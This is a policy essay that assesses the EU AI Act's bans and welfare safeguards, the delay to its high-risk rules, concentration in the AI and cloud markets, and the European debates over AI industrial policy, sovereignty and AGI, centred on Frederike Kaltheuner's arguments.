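The final Act contains more bans than the Commission's draft. ZEVEDI (2024), a German centre for responsible digitalisation, notes that emotion recognition at work moved from the high-risk category to the banned category. Several of the bans cover uses that *Fake AI* had criticised.

| Use | What the Act bans | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric categorisation | Inferring a person's race, beliefs, trade union membership or sexual orientation from their face or other biometric data | Inferring gender; labelling lawfully acquired biometric data; some sorting by law enforcement |
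| Emotion recognition | Use at work and in education | Medical and safety purposes; use elsewhere, including by police and border authorities |
| Crime prediction | Predicting that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime; predictions about places |
| Live facial recognition by police in public | Use in general | Searches for certain victims, missing people and suspects of serious crimes; preventing attacks and threats to life |
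| Social scoring | Scores that lead to unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated penalties | Scoring for a specific lawful purpose, with safeguards if it is high-risk |

Kaltheuner's red line was wider and also covered the detection of gender. Her example of inferring nationality from an accent does not clearly match anything on the list. Narayanan's main example of snake oil, software that rates job applicants from video, remains legal as a high-risk product if it does not infer emotions. The Act bans some practices that Kaltheuner considered impossible in principle, but requires others to be documented and tested.

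People who depend on benefits got some of what Human Rights Watch had asked for. The Act lists as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Before first using such a system, the authority must assess its impact on fundamental rights, including who might be harmed and how the authority would respond. It must send the result to a regulator and put a summary in an EU database. It does not have to publish the whole assessment or consult claimants, and the Act does not define how serious the findings must be before the authority has to abandon the system.

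Anyone may complain to a regulator about a breach of the Act. The regulator must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a ruling, whereas the GDPR lets people go to court if a data protection authority ignores them. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation when an authority makes a seriously harmful decision based on a high-risk system's output. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The explanation could help with an appeal under national law, but it does not itself restore a payment.

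Campaigners also fought a late change that lets providers argue that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk. Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Should Protect People’s Rights* (2023) reproduces a statement in which the organization and 149 other groups asked for the change to be removed. The final text kept it, but it matters less for welfare than the campaign suggested, because any listed system that profiles people still counts as high-risk. Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024) expresses a coalition's disappointment with the final text as a whole.

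### The defence of regulating by risk

Pavlidis, in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, rejects a sharp opposition between rights-based and risk-based approaches and says the Act puts fundamental rights at the heart of a risk-based framework. The Act's bans, impact assessments and explanations support this reading. Human rights law also weighs interests, since a state may limit privacy if the law provides for it and the limit is proportionate to a legitimate aim. In February 2020 a Dutch court found that SyRI violated the right to privacy because its secrecy made it impossible for people to challenge their scores, but the court did not rule out all scoring of people for fraud.

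But a court that weighs interests in this way makes the state defend a particular system. Under the Act, lawmakers assessed whole fields of use in advance and left much of the rest to providers. *The European Union's AI Act* criticises this delegation because it lacks adequate oversight and effective redress. However, SyRI also supports the case for checks in advance. The Dutch government had experimented with the technology since 2006 and passed a law authorising it in 2014, so the remedy came late for anyone the system had wrongly flagged.

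Broad bans have drawbacks too. Suppose an agency has 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent, and can investigate 500. If it picks them at random, it should find about 10 frauds. A scoring tool three times as good as chance would find 30. Banning fraud scores would mean missing those 20 extra frauds, and caseworkers' hunches might replace the scores without being any fairer. But even with the tool, 470 of the 500 people investigated would be honest. The harm to them depends on what a flag triggers, which can range from the nuisance of a document request to a stopped payment that can leave someone without food. This favours Human Rights Watch's presumption against using algorithms to delay or deny benefits over its demand to ban the scores themselves.

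Not all civil liberties groups object to sorting by risk. *Künstliche Intelligenz menschenrechtlich einhegen*, by the German civil rights organisation Humanistische Union, calls the approach sensible in principle, because rules should get stricter as the danger to rights grows, but faults how the Act classifies particular uses. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) doubts that the Act is properly risk-based, since it doesn't analyse benefits as well as risks, relies little on empirical evidence and fixes its categories in advance. A law that met these criticisms would require evidence of how often a benefit system fails and whom it harms. Rights groups need that evidence too, but they would still object to a purely risk-based law because it could let good results elsewhere excuse an unlawful loss to one claimant.

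### The delay until December 2027

The Act's original bans have applied since February 2025. The high-risk rules for benefits, hiring and policing were due in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason. The Commission had asked two private standards bodies for these standards in 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. Human Rights Watch had warned in 2021 that human rights groups would struggle to influence these bodies, but not that the bodies' delays would hold up the law.

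The amendment also added bans, in force since 2 December 2026, which according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* restrict AI used to make non-consensual intimate deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers can therefore add to the list of banned uses, but only by passing new legislation. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment from the opposite side to the rights groups. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only postpones the problem.

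The delay leaves benefit claimants without the high-risk safeguards, including the impact assessment, for at least another year. Many may wait longer, because the 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply, unless they significantly changed the design sooner.

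## General-purpose AI, company power and the idea of an AI race

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI have applied since August 2025, while its high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks. These models fit badly into a law that sorts AI by use, because the company that builds one does not decide what its customers will do with it. The Commission did not mention them in its 2021 draft, and in December 2022 the member states proposed exempting any provider that excluded high-risk uses in its instructions.

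AI Now opposed such exemptions in an April 2023 policy brief, which more than 50 experts and organisations supported. They argued that a standard disclaimer should not shift responsibility away from developers, who make decisions, for instance about training data, that customers cannot later undo. There is no sign that Kaltheuner took part. She was probably still at Human Rights Watch, which interviewed her colleague Anna Bacciarelli about chatbots and human rights in *Pandora's Box* (2023).

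The final Act places duties on the makers of these models, however their customers use them. They must document how they built and tested the model, inform the companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Free open-source models without systemic risk carry fewer duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules do not limit how much of the market one company may control, the subject Kaltheuner took up at AI Now.

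### How a few companies control AI

Amba Kak, an executive director of the AI Now Institute, told governments and AI companies at the UK's AI Safety Summit that a small number of firms owed their power to accumulated data, computing power, talent and capital (*Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*, 2023). In October 2024 the institute applied its analysis to Europe in *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy*, a collection that Kaltheuner edited with Kak, Sarah Myers West and Leevi Saari, who researches the political economy of AI. The introduction, which Kaltheuner co-wrote, lists control over the channels through which AI reaches customers as another source of the firms' power.

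Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips. Start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic gave large technology companies access to their models in return for money and computing power. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, known as hyperscalers, also run the leading clouds, which are networks of data centres that rent out computing power and software. Their clouds include catalogues of AI models, so a business that already rents storage there can easily add a model. Kaltheuner and her co-editors found that some European start-ups used several smaller suppliers, but stopped doing so as they grew and needed access to the hyperscalers' customers and data centres. They explain the French model maker Mistral's partnership with Microsoft the same way.

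*Chasing the AI Cloud in Europe* (Saari and Wu, 2026) puts the American hyperscalers' share of the European cloud market at 70 per cent and European companies' share at 15 per cent. These figures show that the market is concentrated but do not establish misconduct. Kaltheuner has said that competition authorities in Britain, the US and the EU found strong evidence of cloud providers abusing their position. This claim may be too strong for the EU, because the cloud market investigations that the Commission opened in November 2025, discussed in *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, do not in themselves establish abuse.

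### What public money should buy

AI industrial policy is public spending, procurement and regulation meant to build up a country's or region's AI industry. It became more important in Brussels in September 2024, when Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, called for an extra €800 billion a year of public and private investment in the EU economy. Kaltheuner and her co-editors doubted that investing in AI would necessarily pay off. They cited the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated productivity gains well below the industry's promises, although he made that estimate in May 2024, when AI was much weaker. They also questioned the idea of a race, arguing that countries do not compete like players on a field and that "competitiveness" rarely has a clear meaning.

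Their main demand was that public money, land, water and energy come with conditions on labour, climate and accountability. Kaltheuner put this to Green and left-of-centre parties in December 2024, in Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *What the European Commission's focus on AI industrial policy means*. Her model was the US CHIPS Act of 2022, under which companies applying for $150 million or more in chip production subsidies had to submit plans for their workers' child care. The EU's own Chips Act set no social or environmental conditions. She also saw an opportunity for governments to fund long-term digital infrastructure that venture capitalists neglect because they want quick growth.

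In November 2024 she and Saari had started a newsletter, the *EU AI Industrial Policy Monitor*, to follow where such money went. Two months later DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a capable model that had apparently cost far less to train than its American rivals. Some in Brussels concluded that Europe could catch up cheaply. The newsletter's issue of 30 January 2025 argued that DeepSeek would not end concentrated market power, even if training became more efficient. Around the Paris AI Action Summit that February, according to the AI Now Institute, Kaltheuner said Europeans had "fleetingly" thought they had a chance to compete. Her later work explains this pessimism by arguing that a cheaply trained model still needs data centres and customers.

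### How the money may flow back

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its advanced models. Many Europeans took this as proof that they needed AI companies of their own. Kaltheuner and Saari had just begun a series for Tech Policy Press that challenged this conclusion. *What Europe's AI Market Actually Looks Like* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) questions the assumption that more European AI companies are automatically better for Europe. The European Commission counted over 4,100 AI start-ups in the EU, together worth €161 billion, but *Europe's AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) points out that this count is based on where companies have their headquarters, not where their revenue ends up.

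Their example is Lovable, a Swedish company worth $6.6 billion, whose customers build websites and apps by describing them to a chatbot. Lovable sends these requests to models from Anthropic and Google and pays for each use. If a government subsidises businesses to adopt such products, part of the subsidy goes to the model makers and the cloud providers that run the models. Google can profit several times because it supplies Lovable with models and cloud services, owns part of Anthropic, and led Lovable's latest funding round through its venture arm. Suppliers can also become competitors. In April 2026, images on X appeared to show Anthropic's chatbot with an app builder much like Lovable's.

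Lovable could switch to an open-weight model, one that its developer publishes for anyone to download and run. Kaltheuner and Saari call this the most serious counterargument. They reply that only a few laboratories release the largest open-weight models and that running them still takes scarce computing power. This is right about future models but too strong about existing ones, because nobody can switch off a copy a company has already downloaded.

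Money for training European models may end up with the same cloud companies. The EU wants to build "gigafactories", large data centres for training advanced AI. But answering users' requests with a finished model, called inference, continues for as long as people use the model and requires data centres near users around the world. *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud* (Kaltheuner and Saari, 2026) gives the example of DeepL, a German translation company that trains its own models. DeepL used to advertise that it processed customers' data only on its own servers, but in April 2026 it announced a partnership with Amazon's cloud. Kaltheuner and Saari think DeepL needed fast connections for live voice translation and access to Amazon's business customers, and that no European provider could have supplied both.

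European clouds could offer more inference, but they would have to buy the chips before they had the customers. A smaller provider would have to keep paying for idle chips, which Amazon, Microsoft and Google can use for their own products. As a result, the largest model that the German provider IONOS offered in June 2026 had last been among the best in mid-2024. The gigafactories face a similar risk. Saari and Wu cite a forecast that the chips planned for them will be obsolete by 2028, and the first sites are due to open in 2027 or 2028. *The AI Gigafactory* reports that none of the experts consulted saw a clearly justified business case for these sites.

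Public money might even pay for the hyperscalers' buildings. In 2025 the European Investment Fund and an Italian state investor put €200 million into a data centre fund connected with a €3.4 billion site that Apto is building at Lacchiarella, near Milan. Saari and Wu infer that an American hyperscaler will rent the site, because Apto specialises in buildings for such customers and lenders prefer a large tenant who signs in advance, but they say they could not confirm this. Kaltheuner and Saari go further than Saari and Wu's study by citing the site as a case of a public initiative partnering with a large AI company. Even if the inference is right, the public contribution is at most about 6 per cent of the site's cost, and the investors would earn rent in return.

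None of these works measures how much of Europe's public spending on AI reaches American companies. Kaltheuner and Saari say that companies like Lovable spend "a substantial share" of their revenue on models and cloud services, but give no percentage. They explain convincingly how public money can end up with American companies, but a government choosing between subsidizing adoption and subsidizing training would need to know how much does.

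### The case for scale and speed

In June 2026, eight researchers, investors and policy experts published *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario in which Europe moves too slowly on AI and loses its economic and political independence. One of the eight, Maximilian Negele of the University of Oxford, debated Kaltheuner in *Is Europe Getting AI Wrong?* (Jahangir, 2026). The group wants about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power to be on European soil by 2031, even if American companies build much of it. For Negele, sovereignty depends on whether somebody else can switch you off. If Washington threatened to withhold models, Europe could threaten to shut down data centres on its territory. He also wants more venture capital, looser employment rules for highly paid staff and easier migration for engineers. He criticises European politicians for promising to save the climate and the economy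 at once without explaining the trade-offs, an objection that also applies to Kaltheuner's long list of conditions.

Others want lighter intervention. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026) recommends faster permits, a larger electricity grid and deeper capital markets, and opposes excluding providers by nationality. A policy brief from CSDS (2025), a research centre in Brussels, advises Europe to concentrate on applications, a strategy Kaltheuner and Saari consider risky. ECIPE's *EuroStack's Hypocrisy* points out that several companies campaigning for a purely European cloud run their own services on American clouds. This fits Kaltheuner's argument about the pull of the market, but it also suggests that leaving American providers would be expensive.

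Kaltheuner replied that *Europe 2031* presents a bet as a necessity. Its recommendations make sense, she argued, only if larger models keep improving, rivals cannot catch up with the best models, most of the profit goes to whoever owns or uses the best models, and the improvement is worth the extra cost. All this must happen within a few years. She called these assumptions unproven but did not claim they were false.

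She also said that reaching 15 per cent would add as much electricity demand as Germany had in 2024. If electricity use is proportional to computing power, the world's AI would then need at least six or seven times Germany's consumption. Her figure therefore depends on the enormous growth that she calls a hypothesis, and if growth stalled, the same share would need far less power. The electricity demand is a fair objection to the plan if that growth happens, but it can't be combined with the objection that the growth may never come.

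Negele said that computing power would remain valuable even if many companies offered equally good models. Kaltheuner agreed, and saw this as a reason to worry about who owns the data centres. She doubted that legal guarantees would protect Europe, and compared trusting them to believing that the oil trade would keep Russia from going to war. She wants to change the market before investing in it, by making it easier to switch providers and asking whether one company should be allowed to sell cloud services, models and applications together. Negele was open to this but wanted to build data centres at the same time. Those data centres would give Europe less bargaining power than he suggests, because they are of little use without the American models and new chips that Washington could withhold. Kaltheuner's market changes would not produce any computing power by themselves.

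Kaltheuner and her co-editors argued in 2024 that the choice between regulation and innovation is a false one. In their view, weak enforcement of data protection and competition law helped the dominant companies grow and kept other business models from emerging. This may well be true of the large American companies, but it does not show that stricter enforcement would have produced European rivals. *Europe's Tech Sovereignty Package is about reducing risk, not building strength* (Meyers, 2026) makes the related point that Europe must make its economy more competitive as well as reduce its dependence.

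### AGI and existential risk

In her introduction to *Fake AI*, Kaltheuner wrote that the world was not heading towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. She also wrote that the world was not locked in a race that the countries with the least regulation would win.

Later evidence points against Kaltheuner's statement about AGI. AGI had not arrived by early December 2026, but her claim was about the direction of AI development. In March 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that the best ones could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, and that the length of task they could manage had been growing rapidly. A year later Anthropic's Mythos model helped to find thousands of unknown security flaws across every major operating system and web browser, according to the early chapters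 of *Europe 2031*, which recount real events. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has AGI arriving within a few years, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has long put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 50 per cent. Legg works for a company that sells AI, and the AI Futures Project is known for predicting that AGI will come soon. METR's measurements do not depend on either, but they mostly cover software.

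Her statement about the race has held up better. Governments behave as if they were in one, but the least regulated country does not necessarily win. China requires many public chatbots to register and pass a security assessment, yet its best models are only some months behind the American ones. American limits on chip exports, also a form of regulation, have been the Chinese developers' main handicap.

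Kaltheuner is not known to have commented later on existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future) or on the safety agenda of the AI summits. Her known comments on the Paris summit concern Europe's chances and the public interest. When Negele mentioned biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control in their debate, she did not respond. He had mentioned them only to explain what the scenario left out, so her silence is weak evidence of her views.

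Kaltheuner said in July 2026 that she was "more in the camp of AI as a normal technology", using the title of a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor. She meant that AI is useful for many tasks but not for everything, and that it may spread more slowly than people expect. That is a view about the economy, and it doesn't rule out the possibility that a system most businesses adopt slowly could still help one group of people build a weapon.

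Safety researchers have long answered the charge that worrying about future catastrophe distracts from present harm. In The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk welcomed the international agreement on catastrophic risks but insisted that it must not detract from work on bias, privacy and accountability. Jan Brauner, a scientist quoted in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), complained that the industry treated both safety and ethics as an afterthought. The EU AI Act shows that one law can address both kinds of harm, since it restricts emotion recognition at work and requires developers to test their most powerful models for systemic risks. However, regulators have limited staff and politicians have limited attention, so passing both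 sets of rules does not guarantee their enforcement.

The conflict over remedies is more difficult. Kaltheuner wants a market in which customers can easily switch to open-weight models, because this would weaken the dominant companies. Someone who fears misuse may object that nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it. An open market in cloud services does not raise this problem, since a provider can still refuse to run a particular model.

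Much of what Kaltheuner says about company power would matter more if AGI were near. A few companies would still own most of the data centres, and customers who depended on their models would have more to lose if those companies raised prices, became competitors or obeyed an order to cut off access. The Oxford Internet Institute contrasts advanced AI with printing and email, which no single gatekeeper can easily take away. Kaltheuner's doubts about relying on American-owned data centres in Europe would also apply if AI progressed quickly.

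Her advice about timing depends on how AI develops. If good models become cheap and interchangeable, Europe can safely reform the market first and buy computing power later. Saari and Wu likewise suggest waiting for chip prices to fall. But if the best models give their owners a decisive lead within a few years, waiting could do Europe serious harm, and competition law may be too slow to help. Even the complaint against Criteo, a much smaller company, took years to result in a fine.
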